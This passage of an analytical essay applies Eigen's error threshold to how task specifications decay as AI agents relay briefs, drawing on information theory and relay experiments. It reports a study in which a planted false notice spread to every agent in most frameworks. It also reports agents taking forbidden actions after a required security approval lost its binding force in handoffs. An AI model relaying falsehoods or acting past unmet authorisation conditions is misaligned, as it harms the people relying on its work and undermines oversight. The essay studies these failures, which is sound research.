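Background knowledge can even override a requirement that is still in the brief. If each hop reverses the rounding rule with a probability of 1%, the copy agrees with the original less than 80% of the time from the 26th hop on. A subagent that knew this, and knew that 80% of firms round by line, would then do best to round by line regardless of the brief. It would be right for 80% of firms, the same as if the brief had contained no rounding rule.

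The inequality no longer limits the subagent if it can learn about the original in another way. It might find out which of the two firms it is working for by opening the firm's own document, asking the firm, or looking at old invoices.

### When one message branches into many

When each agent briefs several subagents, the message spreads through a tree. Evans and his co-authors analyse a model in which each node passes its copy of a two-valued symbol to b others, and each copy is reversed independently with probability ε. After d levels there are b^d final copies. The question is whether someone who collects all of them can work out the original symbol.

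Each final copy carries at most (1 − 2ε)^(2d) bits, and Evans and colleagues prove that all the copies together carry no more than the sum of these amounts. The total is therefore at most

[b(1 − 2ε)²]^d.

Every level multiplies the number of copies by b and the bound on the information in each copy by (1 − 2ε)². If b(1 − 2ε)² is below 1, the bound on the total information shrinks toward zero. If it is above 1, the chance of identifying the original stays above one half by a fixed margin at any depth. Copying without selection therefore has a sharp threshold here too, but it limits the error rate rather than the length of the message.

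With two branches per node, the threshold is an error rate of 14.6%. At 10% error, a single copy agrees with the original 55% of the time after 10 hops and 50.1% after 30, which is barely better than chance. But a lower bound in the same paper implies that someone with all the final copies could identify the original at least 72% of the time, however deep the tree. At 20% error, the 1,024 copies after ten levels together carry less than 0.04 bits of information about the original. With one branch per node (b = 1), the tree is an ordinary chain, and the condition fails at every error rate above zero.

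Even a thousand final copies leave the original message uncertain, because they share ancestors and so their errors are not independent. At a 10% error rate, both of the first two copies are wrong 1% of the time, and most of their descendants are then likely to be misleading. In another 18% of cases only one of the two is wrong, and its descendants tend to disagree with those of the other.

How the collector combines the copies also matters. A simple majority vote over all the final copies works up to the same error rate as the best possible method, a result that Mossel calls surprising. With three branches per node, that rate is 21%. If each group of three instead votes and passes only the winner up to the next vote, the method fails above 16.7%. It does worse because each round discards whether the vote was unanimous or two to one, and therefore how reliable the result was.

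These thresholds apply to symbols with two values. Mossel lists the exact threshold for three values as an open problem.

None of this helps an agent at the end of one branch. The extra information comes from comparing copies, and the agent has only one. That copy has gone through as many hops as it would have in a chain without branches, so its chance of agreeing with the original is still ½(1 + (1 − 2ε)^d). In the example this is 55% after ten hops, whether there are 1,023 other copies or none. The agent's siblings may also be working on different parts of the software, from briefs that never included the rounding rule.

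The agent would benefit from the tree only if someone collected the copies, compared them to work out the original and sent back the result, through hops that could introduce new errors. Branching alone doesn't provide for such comparisons, but designers can do so with redundancy and error-correcting codes.

Biologists compare living species to infer the traits of an ancestor. By comparing the decayed enamelin genes of many mammals, they may be able to reconstruct much of the gene that those mammals inherited, but an armadillo has only its own copy and so cannot restore the gene this way.

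## What would count as selection in a chain of AI agents?

Armadillos lost a working enamel gene because those with a damaged copy did no worse than those with a good one. A specification can be lost in the same way if agents pass on damaged briefs as readily as intact ones. Having a reviewer send bad briefs back to be rewritten is not yet selection in Eigen's sense, and without such selection the specification still decays.

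### Earlier borrowings from Eigen

Researchers have applied the error threshold outside genetics before. *An error limit for the evolution of language* (Nowak, Krakauer and Dress, 1999) describes a limit that sounds like Eigen's but concerns communication. In its model, speakers and listeners benefit from understanding each other but sometimes mistake one signal for another. A new signal lets speakers refer to one more thing but makes the existing signals easier to confuse, and at some point the added confusion cancels the benefit.

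In Plotkin and Nowak's *Language Evolution and Information Theory* (2000), a listener understands signal i with probability 1/Σ_k s_ik, where s_ik is the similarity of signals i and k, and the fitness of a language is the sum of these probabilities over all its signals. If any two different signals have a similarity of 0.1, a language with ten signals has a fitness of 5.3, one with a hundred has 9.2, and none can exceed 10. Languages get past this limit by combining signals into words. Ten signals make a hundred two-signal words, and although listeners understand each word only 28% of the time, the fitness rises to 27.7.

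In this model, longer words let a language express more, so length has the opposite effect from the one it has in Eigen's model. This model also has no message that people copy repeatedly. It gives no reason to expect a maximum length for a specification.

*From Quasispecies to Universal Grammar* (Nowak, 2002) offers a closer parallel. In its model, children learn a grammar from a parent's sentences, sometimes wrongly, and people who communicate better leave more offspring. One grammar comes to dominate if children learn accurately enough. Below that level of accuracy, called the *coherence threshold*, all the candidate grammars remain about equally common. A grammar's advantage depends on how many people already use it, so the winner depends on the starting mixture. Agents that trusted whichever version of a requirement most other agents held would be selecting in the same way, and would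 preserve a widespread mistake as firmly as the original requirement.

*Paleolithic Punctuations and Equilibria* (Andersson, 2011) applies Eigen's formula directly to explain why stone technology hardly advanced for very long periods, even though its makers may have been clever enough to invent more. Part of a toolmaker's skill passes only through personal contact, so it lasts only if people keep learning it from others before those others die. Andersson represents this skill as a string of binary symbols. Each time step lasts about 150 years, so no one who teaches in one step is still teaching in the next. The longest string that selection can keep is then ln σ / (−ln q), as for RNA.

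He next lets fitness grow in proportion to the string's length, N. In his simulations the population settles at a length of about −1/ln q, regardless of the strength of selection or how often inventions occur. At 99% fidelity this "Glass Ceiling" is about 100 symbols, which is lower than Eigen's threshold. If σ equals N, then σQ is Nq^N, which peaks at about 100 symbols and falls to 1, Eigen's threshold, at about 640. A string between those lengths could persist alone, but strings of about 100 symbols leave more intact copies and displace it.

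The account remains a hypothesis, because Andersson has no measurement of q for Palaeolithic teaching and calls his simulated lengths fictive. But his ways around the length limit apply well to specifications. People can teach more carefully, find a more compact description of the same skill, or store part of it outside the brain, for instance by keeping a finished tool as a model. Andersson adds that careful teaching takes extra effort from the start but brings a benefit only once a more complex technology has developed. In his preliminary simulations, even a very small penalty for careful teaching drove fidelity to its minimum. Designers of agent systems have an easier time, because they can build in accuracy before it brings a benefit.

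Andersson's later model, in *Fidelity and the Emergence of Stable and Cumulative Sociotechnical Systems* (2013), treats the fidelity of a skill as the fidelity of its components raised to the power of its complexity, which is the same relation as Q = q^L. In the model, complex skills within single groups tended to crash even when fidelity was high. They became stable mainly when something also limited the damage an error could do.

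### Eigen's terms in delegation

| Eigen's theory | Delegation | Weak point of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An independent requirement | Requirements often depend on one another |
| Per-symbol fidelity, q | Chance that a requirement survives a hop | Some requirements are much easier to lose |
| Generation | Hop | The original usually still exists somewhere |
| Master sequence | The specification as first written | A "fitter" version is unwelcome |
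| Selective advantage, σ | How much more often intact briefs become the source of later briefs | Usually 1 |

The match is reasonable for symbols. If the billing specification refers to a table of tax rates and a brief omits the table, the requirement to apply those rates is useless even if its wording survives. The table and the requirement should then count as one symbol, because counting them separately would overstate L.

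The same average q can describe very different patterns of loss. Suppose that 40 requirements survive a hop 99% of the time on average. Each might have a 99% chance, or 39 might always survive while agents drop the last one 40% of the time. The chance of an intact brief after one hop is similar, at 67% and 60%. After ten hops, a brief has lost nearly four requirements on average in the first case and at most one in the second. An experiment should therefore report survival for each requirement as well as the mean.

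A hop corresponds well to a generation as long as each agent works only from the brief it receives, not from the original.

An agent writes as many briefs as the plan of work requires, whether or not its own brief is intact, so σ is 1 unless a reviewer, a test or a person intervenes.

The reviewer's preferences also matter. Spiegelman's experiment selected for RNA that copied quickly, and the RNA lost its genes. A reviewer who prefers short, readable briefs may likewise favour ones that omit requirements.

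### One chain with a checker

The following model is a new derivation, not a result from the literature, and its acceptance rates are illustrative. An agent drafts a brief for the next agent. A checker accepts an intact draft with probability a and a corrupted one with probability b. After each rejection, the agent writes a new draft from the same input, until one passes.

When the agent's own input is intact, a draft is intact and passes with probability aQ. It is corrupted and passes with probability b(1 − Q). The brief that finally goes out is therefore intact with probability

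R = aQ / (aQ + b(1 − Q)).

After d hops, the chance that the specification is still complete is R^d. For 40 requirements at q = 0.99, Q is 67%. If the checker accepts every intact draft and one corrupted draft in ten (a = 1 and b = 0.1), R is 95.3%. The specification then has a 62% chance of still being complete after 10 hops, compared with 1.8% without the checker.

An agent needs an average of 1.4 drafts while its input is intact. After the first loss, every draft is corrupted and the average rises to ten drafts per agent, so a chain of ten hops needs about 30 drafts. R is still below 1 for any checker that ever passes a corrupted draft, so the decay continues. The checker raises the number of hops by which half of all chains fail from fewer than two to about 14.

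Only the ratio a/b affects R. A stricter checker that accepts half of the intact drafts and 5% of the corrupted ones gives the same 62% but needs twice as many drafts. If the ratio is below 1, retries do harm. Suppose the reviewer who likes short briefs accepts every corrupted draft and only half of the intact ones. The chain is then intact after ten hops only 0.1% of the time, so having no reviewer would be better.

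Real systems also limit retries. If the agent may write at most three drafts and must send the third even if the checker rejects it, the chance of an intact chain falls from 62% to 47%.

### Briefs that compete

Now suppose each hop has a large pool of briefs. An agent takes one at random and drafts a copy, and the checker accepts or rejects it as before. After a rejection, the next attempt starts with another random brief from the pool. The accepted drafts form the next pool.

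If a share y of the pool is intact, a new draft is intact with probability Qy. After the check, the share of intact briefs is

y′ = aQy / (aQy + b(1 − Qy)).

Setting y′ equal to y and writing σ for a/b gives

y = (σQ − 1) / (Q(σ − 1)).

This is above zero only if σQ is greater than 1. That condition is Eigen's threshold, with the checker's preference for intact drafts as the selective advantage.

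For the same 40 requirements and the same checker, σ is 10 and y is 94.5%. A large pool stays at that level indefinitely. The two-class formula for Eigen's tank gives 63% for the same values because it describes copies before selection. In the pool, 63% of drafts are intact when they reach the checker, and 94.5% of those that pass it are intact. The higher figure is the relevant one because agents work only from accepted briefs.

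Both arrangements use the same checker, and a single hop of the chain does slightly better than the pool, but they differ in which drafts compete. In the chain, the checker chooses among drafts of one brief. If that brief has lost the rounding rule, all its drafts lack it too, and one of them eventually becomes the next brief, however many the checker rejects. In the pool, drafts of a corrupted brief compete with drafts of intact ones. Most of the corrupted drafts fail and copies of intact briefs take their places, so a corrupted brief can die out.

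Even a pool of two briefs helps. Suppose each hop keeps two accepted briefs, and both briefs at the next hop can be copied from the same one. After ten hops, a brief picked at random is intact 90% of the time. The pool needs about 34 drafts over those hops, only slightly more than the single chain's 30, because a chain that has lost a requirement uses ten drafts on every further hop. After 100 hops, the pool has a 61% chance of still containing an intact brief, compared with 1.6% for two chains that never exchange briefs. The pool will still lose the specification eventually, because chance can remove both intact briefs at once, but about ten times more slowly than a single chain.

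Longer specifications need a better checker, because a large pool keeps the specification only if a/b exceeds 1/Q, and 1/Q grows exponentially with length. The last two columns of the table assume that a/b is 10.

| Requirements | Intact drafts, Q | a/b must exceed | One chain after 10 hops | Large pool, indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 67% | 1.5 | 62% | 94.5% |
| 200 | 13% | 7.5 | 0.7% | 28% |
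| 500 | 0.7% | 152 | practically 0 | none |

A checker only slightly better than chance is enough to preserve a specification with 40 requirements. With 500 requirements, the checker has to pass intact drafts 152 times as often as corrupted ones. A checker that accepts 1% of corrupted drafts cannot do this, because even if it passes every intact draft, the ratio is only 100.

These ratios are for a checker that is as likely to pass a brief missing one requirement as one missing twenty, as on Eigen's single peak. A checker that goes down the list item by item would probably do better with the longer gaps. Suppose it has an independent 10% chance of overlooking each missing requirement. A brief missing two requirements then passes 1% of the time. This is the multiplicative landscape, on which a specification has no maximum length if the population is infinite. With 500 requirements, 57% of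 the briefs in a large pool would be intact after the check.

Even with an item-by-item checker, a long single chain rarely preserves the whole specification. All 500 requirements survive one hop 60% of the time, but they survive ten hops only 0.6% of the time. The checker does greatly reduce the work of retrying if the agent rewrites only the rejected items. When the input is intact, an agent that rewrites the whole brief after each rejection needs 92 drafts on average. An agent that rewrites only the rejected items writes about 505 items in total, little more than a single draft. Each requirement already missing from the input multiplies the number of whole drafts by about ten, but adds only about nine items to the total for item-by-item repair.

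*Position* (Meyerson and Qiu, 2025) derives a similar gap for agents that improve a text made of k blocks. If each rewritten block has an even chance of being right, an agent that rewrites the whole text needs about 2^k attempts to get every block right at once, while the number of attempts grows only in proportion to k if the agent works on one block at a time. The derivation assumes that a program can tell where each block begins and ends, a condition that a numbered list of requirements would meet better than a page of prose.

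### What the checker can see

So far the checker has been able to compare each draft with an intact brief. In practice, it may only be able to compare the draft with the brief the agent received. For a single chain, this doesn't change the numbers. While the specification is intact, the received brief is as good a standard as the original, and after the first loss the chain has failed whichever standard the checker uses.

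Selection in a pool of briefs requires checking copies against a standard that does not decay along with them. A checker that compares each copy only with its immediate source will accept a faithful copy of a brief that has already lost the rounding rule as readily as a faithful copy of an intact brief. Intact lineages then have no advantage over corrupted ones (σ = 1), and the share of intact briefs in even a very large pool falls by 4.7% per hop, as in the single chain.

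Even in a single chain, a checker with the original can also show when an agent's input is likely to be wrong. In the example, it rejects three drafts in a row 2.6% of the time if the agent's input was intact and 73% of the time if it was not. Repeated rejection therefore suggests an error earlier in the chain. Another draft from the same input can't fix that error, so the agent would do better to ask for the original.

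The average acceptance rate can also mislead. A checker might detect any loss among 36 of the 40 requirements but miss losses among the other four, perhaps because it never checks that kind of detail. It would accept only about 8% of corrupted drafts, so it would look slightly better than the checker with b = 0.1. But intact briefs would have no advantage over those that lack one of the four. Even in a large pool, the chance that all four survive would be 67% after ten hops and 1.8% after 100. An agent and a checker built on the same model could easily share such a blind spot. Meyerson and Qiu consider agents with uncorrelated errors essential to error correction and call developing them an open problem. Shared blind spots are also a concern when agents vote.

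*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well existing systems reject errors. Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions and followed its spread through six multi-agent frameworks. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on the notice, including in systems where one agent was a reviewer or quality tester. They also fitted a model in which each agent has some chance per round of dropping the false claim, whether by forgetting it, correcting itself or checking elsewhere. The fitted chance was between zero and 2.5%, depending on how the agents were connected.

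This suggests that a corrupted brief rarely disappears on its own. The experiment did not measure a or b, so it is less informative about them. Agents have good reason to believe their instructions, so an error planted there is harder to reject than one in a colleague's draft. The experiment also tracked a false statement that agents added, whereas the typical error in a brief may be an omission.

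That distinction matters for the remedy Xie and colleagues propose. Their software splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. If a claim contradicts the record, the software returns the message for rewriting, up to a fixed number of times, and blocks the claim if the contradiction remains. This kept planted errors out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. The record outlasts any one message, so the software can catch an inherited error that a comparison with the previous message would miss. But it checks only the claims in a message, so it can't detect a requirement that the agent has dropped. To catch omissions, a checker has to look for each item on the original list in the draft.

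### Briefs that shrink on the way down

A genome keeps roughly the same length when it is copied, but a subagent often needs only part of the specification. Meyerson and Qiu analyse a software repair system in which each agent sees a single function and a short description of what it should do, so each agent has far less to read than if it received the whole program. They assume that every description is correct, which they call a strong assumption, and it may not hold when agents delegate.

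Suppose an agent divides 40 requirements between two subagents, each of these divides its share between two more, and so on for three levels. The eight subagents at the bottom are each assigned five requirements. If each requirement has a 99% chance of surviving each hop, each of these subagents has an 86% chance of receiving its complete list, compared with 30% if the whole specification had passed through three hops.

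The finished software needs all eight lists to be complete, and each of the 40 requirements has still gone through three hops, so the chance that all of them arrive remains 30%.

Requirements that apply to every subagent make errors more likely. A rule that all eight subagents must follow, such as how to handle currencies, passes through every branch of the tree, so it has to be copied 14 times, compared with three for a local requirement. If ten of the 40 requirements are of this kind, the chance that every subagent has everything it needs drops to 10%. Dividing the work reduces L for each agent but can increase the total number of copies that have to be right.

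Dividing the work among subagents also makes the checker's task harder. A brief with five of the 40 requirements may be exactly right for its subagent or may have lost several that belonged in it, and the checker can't tell which from the original specification alone. It must also know how the agent divided the work, and it has to read all the briefs together to be sure that none of the requirements was left out of every brief.

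## How much of a specification survives when language models relay it?

The examples so far assumed that each requirement has a 99% chance of surviving a hop. Experiments with real models give very different figures. In one, a model relayed a list of facts six times without losing any. In another, two-thirds of the details in a short news story were lost after 20 hops. In a third, a single handoff more than halved the accuracy of the final answer.

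In most of these experiments, each model sees only the previous model's message and writes the next one, as in the children's game of telephone. Mohamed and colleagues ran chains of translations in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) and found that repeated generation distorts information. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2025), Perez and colleagues studied the attractors of such chains, the states that texts drift toward as models keep retelling them. Zeng objects in *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) that most such work tracked translations or social content rather than the facts that one agent needs from another to carry out a task.

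### Instructed to copy everything

In a July 2026 preprint, Zeng, an independent researcher, describes a test that is closer to delegation. Each brief contains twelve invented facts about a software migration, an incident or a delivery, such as who owns a ticket, how many days remain and which step has to wait for another. Each agent receives only the previous message and must reissue the complete handoff. After each hop, a strong model answers twelve questions using only the latest message, and a program compares its answers with the original facts. Because the facts are invented, the model can't fill in a missing one from general knowledge.

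DeepSeek-v4-flash relayed 100 briefs in each of five formats, and at least 97.3% of the facts survived six hops in every format. The best format was ordinary prose with an instruction to convey every fact and keep numbers, names and codes word for word. All 1,200 facts in those briefs were still correct after the sixth hop.

A run of 1,200 facts without a loss is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 0.25% over six hops, or one fact in 2,400 per hop. Even at that rate, a specification would have an even chance of arriving complete after about 1,700 requirement-hops (requirements multiplied by hops), compared with 69 at 99% fidelity. A specification of 40 requirements could then pass through about 40 hops. This estimate extrapolates from short briefs, and longer ones may fare worse. A second model, mimo-v2.5-pro, did slightly worse with the same instruction. It had 99.9% of the facts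 after one hop and 99.5% after six by a stricter measure that looks for the original wording, a loss of about one fact in 1,250 per hop. Zeng's budget ran out before all the chains in that run were complete.

DeepSeek lost few facts, mostly at the first hop. When it had to turn the prose brief into a flat list of labels and values, about 2.7% of the facts were missing after one hop, and that share stayed level over the remaining five. Converting a brief into a new format seems riskier than copying a message already in that format. Free prose without the extra instruction was an exception because it kept losing facts throughout the chain, though only 0.4 percentage points between the first and sixth hops.

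Real agents do other work while they relay a brief, so Zeng also asked the agent at each hop to decide which element was most time-critical and explain why. The messages grew by 24–53%, but the share of surviving facts changed by less than two percentage points in every format. A program removed the analysis before forwarding the handoff, so the next agent still received a complete copy.

### What a small model loses

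Zeng repeated the test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model that has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and runs on an ordinary graphics card. The model relayed 50 briefs under the same rules. After six hops, 61% to 82% of the facts were still right, depending on the format. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Format | Right after 1 hop | Right after 6 hops | Average fidelity per later hop |
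|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with the instruction to be precise | 96% | 82% | 96.8% |
| JSON with six fixed fields | 80% | 75% | 98.8% |
| Lines of subject, predicate and object | 82% | 61% | 94.3% |
| Lines of label and value | 77% | 62% | 96.0% |

The small model lost a fifth of the facts when it first converted a brief to JSON, a format that stores information under named fields, but only about 1.2% at each later hop, so no single q describes both stages. For precise prose, fidelity was 96.2% at the first hop and 96.8% afterwards, so a constant q works well.

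If both formats kept losing facts at these rates, JSON would overtake precise prose at about the tenth hop. Zeng makes the same extrapolation but warns that it goes beyond the measured range. Zeng suggests that JSON loses facts more slowly because its fixed fields give each fact a stable address. Models have also seen a lot of JSON in training, which could explain the difference too, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

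These averages don't measure how many briefs kept all twelve facts. If the facts were lost independently, an average of 82% would leave about 9% of the briefs complete, and an average of 61% would leave 0.3%.

### Planted errors

In another test with the small model, each chain split after the third hop into a clean version and one in which a program had replaced one owner's name with a different plausible name. Both versions ran for three more hops. The wrong name survived to the end in 83–100% of the altered versions, depending on the format, and the right name survived in 86–100% of the clean ones. The model copied the error about as reliably as the correct name, just as a miscopied RNA molecule still works as a template.

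The test covers only the 164 of 200 chains in which the right name survived to the third hop. It also used an error that, as Zeng acknowledges, no agent could have corrected, because nothing else in the brief identified the owner. An error that contradicts another line of the brief might not last as long. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026), a paper on losses between the stages of AI pipelines, reports that Huang and colleagues used an inspector agent to undo up to 96.4% of the errors they had planted in other agents' responses, though even an inspector would need access to the original to correct an arbitrary name.

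### Asked for "the important parts"

Language models are rarely told to copy a text faithfully. In *Lost Before Translation*, a preprint from February, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) asked each agent to share "the important parts" of a text with the next. The text was an invented 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. They marked 26 elements in it, including names, dates, percentages, quotations and hedges. They ran 100 chains of 100 hops each, with a fresh call to Gemini 3.0 Flash at every hop.

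On average, 8.8 elements (34%) survived 100 hops. Most of the loss came in the first 20 hops, after which the number settled at about nine. A constant fidelity of about 0.989 per hop would give the same final result, but would spread the loss over all 100 hops. A constant fidelity of 0.948 would fit the first 20 hops but leave almost nothing by hop 100.

| Hops | Elements observed | Predicted with q = 0.989 | Predicted with q = 0.948 |
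|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 20 | about 9 | 21 | 9 |
| 50 | about 9 | 15 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0.1 |

A plateau can appear even if each element's fidelity is constant. Suppose that nine elements always survive and the other 17 have a *half-life* of three hops, meaning that half of those left disappear every three hops. On average, 9.2 elements remain after 20 hops and nine after 100. The average fidelity rises because the fragile elements disappear early and the robust ones remain.

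Fidelity may also rise because the text itself changes. The story shrank to about 50 words, which leaves the next agent little to cut. Ghafouri and Ferrara describe this kind of feedback, in which each step makes the text more structured, and so makes the next version more likely to have a similar structure.

The survival of different kinds of content gives some evidence on this.

| Kind of content | Surviving after 100 hops | Half-life in hops |
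|---|---|---|
| Place name | 100% | over 100 |
| Organisation, sum of money, quantities | about half or more | over 100 |
| People's names, dates, vote count | 25–50% | 7–57 |
| Percentages, durations, quotations | under 25% | 1–3 |
| Claims and hedges | under 25% | 1 |

At least one kind of content in the middle row had a half-life of only seven hops, yet at least a quarter of it survived to the end. At a constant rate of loss, only 0.005% would have survived. Differences between kinds of content therefore cannot explain the whole plateau. Elements of the same kind may still differ, so the feedback remains unproven. Relaying a 50-word text made entirely of fragile elements would be a good test. If they survived, the length and structure of the text would matter more than the kind of content.

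The order of loss comes from a single news story with one place name, one organisation and one sum of money, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other texts. The general pattern is still plausible, and it is bad for specifications. A summary of the billing software would probably keep the firm's name and the program's purpose, but the rule to round tax on each line looks more like the details that disappeared.

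The plateau also differs from Eigen's equilibrium, in which selection preserves some complete copies. The chains of summaries settled on a shorter message, more like Spiegelman's shrinking RNA, although no copies competed with one another. The news story lost about three-quarters of its words and kept what Gemini treated as important.

After the last hop, the model rewrote the message for a human reader. The average number of elements rose only from 8.7 to 8.8, so the losses were permanent, as the data-processing inequality would suggest. In related experiments, people rated relayed texts as more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them, so a reviewer who sees only the final version could easily approve it despite the missing facts.

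### Certainty drifts towards the middle

Hedges disappeared quickly from the library story, but relaying can also make a confident text more cautious. Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, with the same facts but different degrees of certainty. The versions initially ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 (very tentative) to 10 (absolutely certain). After 100 hops, their averages were all around 4.4, within 0.6 points of one another.

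The texts that started out assertive averaged about 4.5 and those that started out tentative about 4.3, so an agent at the end of a chain could hardly have used the remaining difference to tell them apart.

In a specification, how firmly a sentence is worded is part of the requirement. "Round the tax on each line" is an order, while "rounding by line might be preferable" leaves the choice to the developer. If both drift towards the same moderate wording, a later agent may ignore the order or treat the preference as binding, even though both sentences still mention rounding.

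### Requirements that stop being binding

Sun, Wang and colleagues tested this loss of force directly in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, an August 2026 preprint. In one of their examples, the task is to send out a summary of a supplier before a deadline, but sharing it externally requires a security approval that is missing. A reviewer with access to the full policy flags the problem. The handoff message then describes the approval as a formality that can wait, and the agent that receives it tries to send the summary.

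In all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, the reviewer recognised the unmet condition. The condition always remained binding when the handoff stated it directly, but it stopped being binding in 70 of 72 runs (97.2%) when the handoff came from a simulated chain of summaries.

That figure includes conditions that disappeared altogether. In 73.6% of the runs, the handoff no longer named the missing approval, so at most about a quarter of the runs still named it without making it binding. Runs in which the surrounding notes repeatedly described the risk as low give clearer evidence that conditions lose force. The condition stopped being binding in 76.4% of those runs, but the handoff failed to name what was missing in only 37.5%. By Sun and colleagues' measure, at least 38.9% of the handoffs therefore still named the condition but no longer made it binding.

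Sun and colleagues also compared handoffs with different numbers of summarising steps. The condition stopped being binding in 25% of the handoffs with one step and in all of those with two, three or four. These results don't measure fidelity per hop, because a single model response simulated all the steps, the procedures also differed in format, and those with three or four steps added pressure to agree on delivery. Format alone had a large effect in the main experiment, where summaries that kept a fixed structure lost the binding condition in 27.8% of runs instead of 97.2%.

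To test whether damaged handoffs could be repaired, Sun and colleagues gave an executing agent 64 handoffs, most of which were damaged, twice each. Only 6.2% of the responses recognised that the condition blocked the action, and 85.2% chose a forbidden action. The researchers then inserted a full statement from the original record, specifying that the action must stop, which approval was missing, who could give it, and what to do in the meantime. Recognition rose to 99.2%, and no response chose a forbidden action.

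Recognition reached only 40.6% without the explicit label that the action must stop, but stayed above 90% when any one of the other three parts was omitted. This complicates a count of symbols, because a single requirement can depend on several pieces of text, and the short phrase that makes it binding may matter more than the details.

An instruction to check for authorisation before acting also helped. It reduced forbidden actions to 1.6% but left the handoffs as damaged as before. The final action alone therefore doesn't show whether the requirement survived. If the agent passed the same handoff on, the next agent would inherit the damage.

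The rates of forbidden action partly reflect an experimental rule, given to the executing agent, that caveats do not block an action. Across all handoff types, the condition stopped being binding in 16% to 70% of handoffs, depending on which of the six model configurations in the main experiment was used.

### From 90.7% to 22.5%

Zeng cites a fall in accuracy from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, reported in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026), a technical note released as a preprint in March. The study tested gpt-4.1-mini on 200 four-option exam-style questions from MMLU. A single agent that saw the questions scored 90.7%. Relays of two, three and five agents scored 41.2%, 43.5% and 22.5%, while guessing would give 25%.

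These scores came from separate relays rather than successive points in one chain. More than two-thirds of the total loss appeared with the first handoff, and adding a third agent caused no further loss. If each handoff had reduced the margin over guessing by the same factor, three agents would have scored only about 29%.

The first agent's instructions probably explain much of the drop. The agent had to write two or three paragraphs on what the question was asking and which areas of knowledge were relevant, without answering it. It did not have to repeat the question or the four options, and no later agent could see them. If the message left out the options, the last agent had to choose a letter without knowing what it stood for.

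Ao and colleagues then replaced the prose with four probabilities, one for each option. On 50 of the questions, a relay of three agents scored 75.2% with this format and 58.1% with prose. The four numbers leave out the content of the question but preserve what the last agent needs to choose a letter. *The Decomposition Tax* reaches a similar conclusion, that which information gets through a handoff matters more than how much.

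### Why the results disagree

The instructions given to the agents explain much of the disagreement.

| Task of each agent | Early losses | Later losses |
|---|---|---|
| Copy everything, with a strong model | 0–3% of facts at the first hop | Close to zero |
| Copy everything, with a small model | 4–23% of facts at the first hop | About 1–6% per hop |
| Share the important parts | About 5% of elements per hop for 20 hops | Close to zero |
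| Analyse a question for others to answer | Three-quarters of the margin over guessing at the first handoff | None with a third agent, but no margin left with five |

An agent asked for the important parts can leave out a percentage and still have followed its instructions, but the same omission is a mistake if the agent was asked for a complete handoff. Both omissions reduce q, but a more careful model would make only the second kind less often. Zeng likewise argues that accuracy collapses when agents have to transform the content or when the model is weak, and that passing text along a chain does not by itself cause the collapse.

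Zeng's extra analysis task supports this explanation. The agents in that test also analysed each brief, but they sent a complete copy along with the analysis, and almost nothing was lost. In Ao and colleagues' relays, the analysis replaced the question. How much survives may therefore depend on whether the original content stays in the message, regardless of how much other work the agents do.

The comparison is still not controlled, because the experiments also used different models, texts and measures. A better experiment would send the same briefs through the same model with instructions to copy, summarise or analyse them.

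Agents that delegate real work tend to do all of these at once. An agent might copy the table of tax rates exactly, summarise the firm's reasons for ordering the software and turn the remaining requirements into a plan. Each part of the specification would then have a different fidelity, and one average would describe none of them well. He's estimate that about one brief in sixteen goes off-target comes from working systems, but it is a rate for whole briefs, not for these separate parts.

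### Are the errors equal, constant and independent?

Eigen's formula for the fraction of perfect copies, q^L, assumes that all symbols are equally easy to copy. The relay experiments contradict this assumption most clearly. In the library story, the place name always survived 100 hops, while hedges had a half-life of one hop. If one requirement in a list were as fragile as those hedges and the others always survived, the list would have only a 3% chance of being complete after five hops.

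In most of the chains, the error rate is not constant from hop to hop either. Zeng's small model with precise prose is closest to constant. In the others, most of the loss happens in the first rewriting or the first few summaries, so a q measured at the first hop would overstate the loss over a long chain, and a q measured late in the chain would miss the initial loss.

Independence is harder to judge. Zeng's planted errors had no detectable effect on the other eleven facts in the brief, which suggests that one wrong fact does not usually corrupt the others. This is considerably uncertain for free prose, where the data are consistent with a loss of up to 13 percentage points. An owner's name is also a favourable case, because no other fact depends on it. A wrong table of tax rates could make many other requirements useless.

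Ghafouri and Ferrara found that the survival of one item can depend on what else is in the text. They relayed arguments about two public disputes, sometimes alone and sometimes in groups of four. When the argument that denser housing reduces emissions was relayed alone, 34% of its content survived 100 hops, but only 14% survived when it was grouped with three others. The argument for free speech on campus kept more of its content in a group (27%) than alone (18%). Grouping the arguments also made the text longer, so competition between them may not be the only cause. Still, a requirement that survives in a short brief may disappear from one that contains more striking requirements.

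None of these results measures how often a complete list survives, which is what q^L predicts. In the strong model's weakest result, an average of 97.3% of the twelve facts survived. With that average, 72% of briefs would be complete if losses were independent, 68% if no brief ever lost more than one fact, and 97% if all twelve facts were always lost together. Zeng scored every fact in every message, so the actual share can be calculated from existing data.

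Ao and colleagues prove a result that needs none of the three assumptions. Let Y be what the last agent has to get right, M₀ the original message and M_d the message after d hops. If each message depends only on the one before it, the information lost about Y is

I(Y; M₀) − I(Y; M_d) = Σ_k I(Y; M_{k−1} | M_k),

where k runs from 1 to d. Each term is the information about Y that was in one message but is no longer in the next. By the data-processing inequality, no term can be negative, but a single term may account for nearly all of the total. The number of hops alone therefore does not determine how much of a specification survives.

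## Do longer documents lose a larger share at each step?

The relay experiments used short messages, such as twelve-fact briefs or a 195-word news story, while the specification for a real software project can be many pages long. Eigen's formula for the chance of a perfect copy, q^L, uses the same q whether L is 12 or 1,200. That is plausible for RNA, because a polymerase normally adds one nucleotide at a time. A language model reads the whole document before it writes anything, so the document's length could affect how well the model copies each part.

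Average losses are enough to test whether longer documents lose a larger share at each step. If q is constant and nothing restores a lost symbol, the average share of a document that survives d steps is q^d, whatever its length, so long and short documents should lose the same percentage at each step.

### Edits that cancel out

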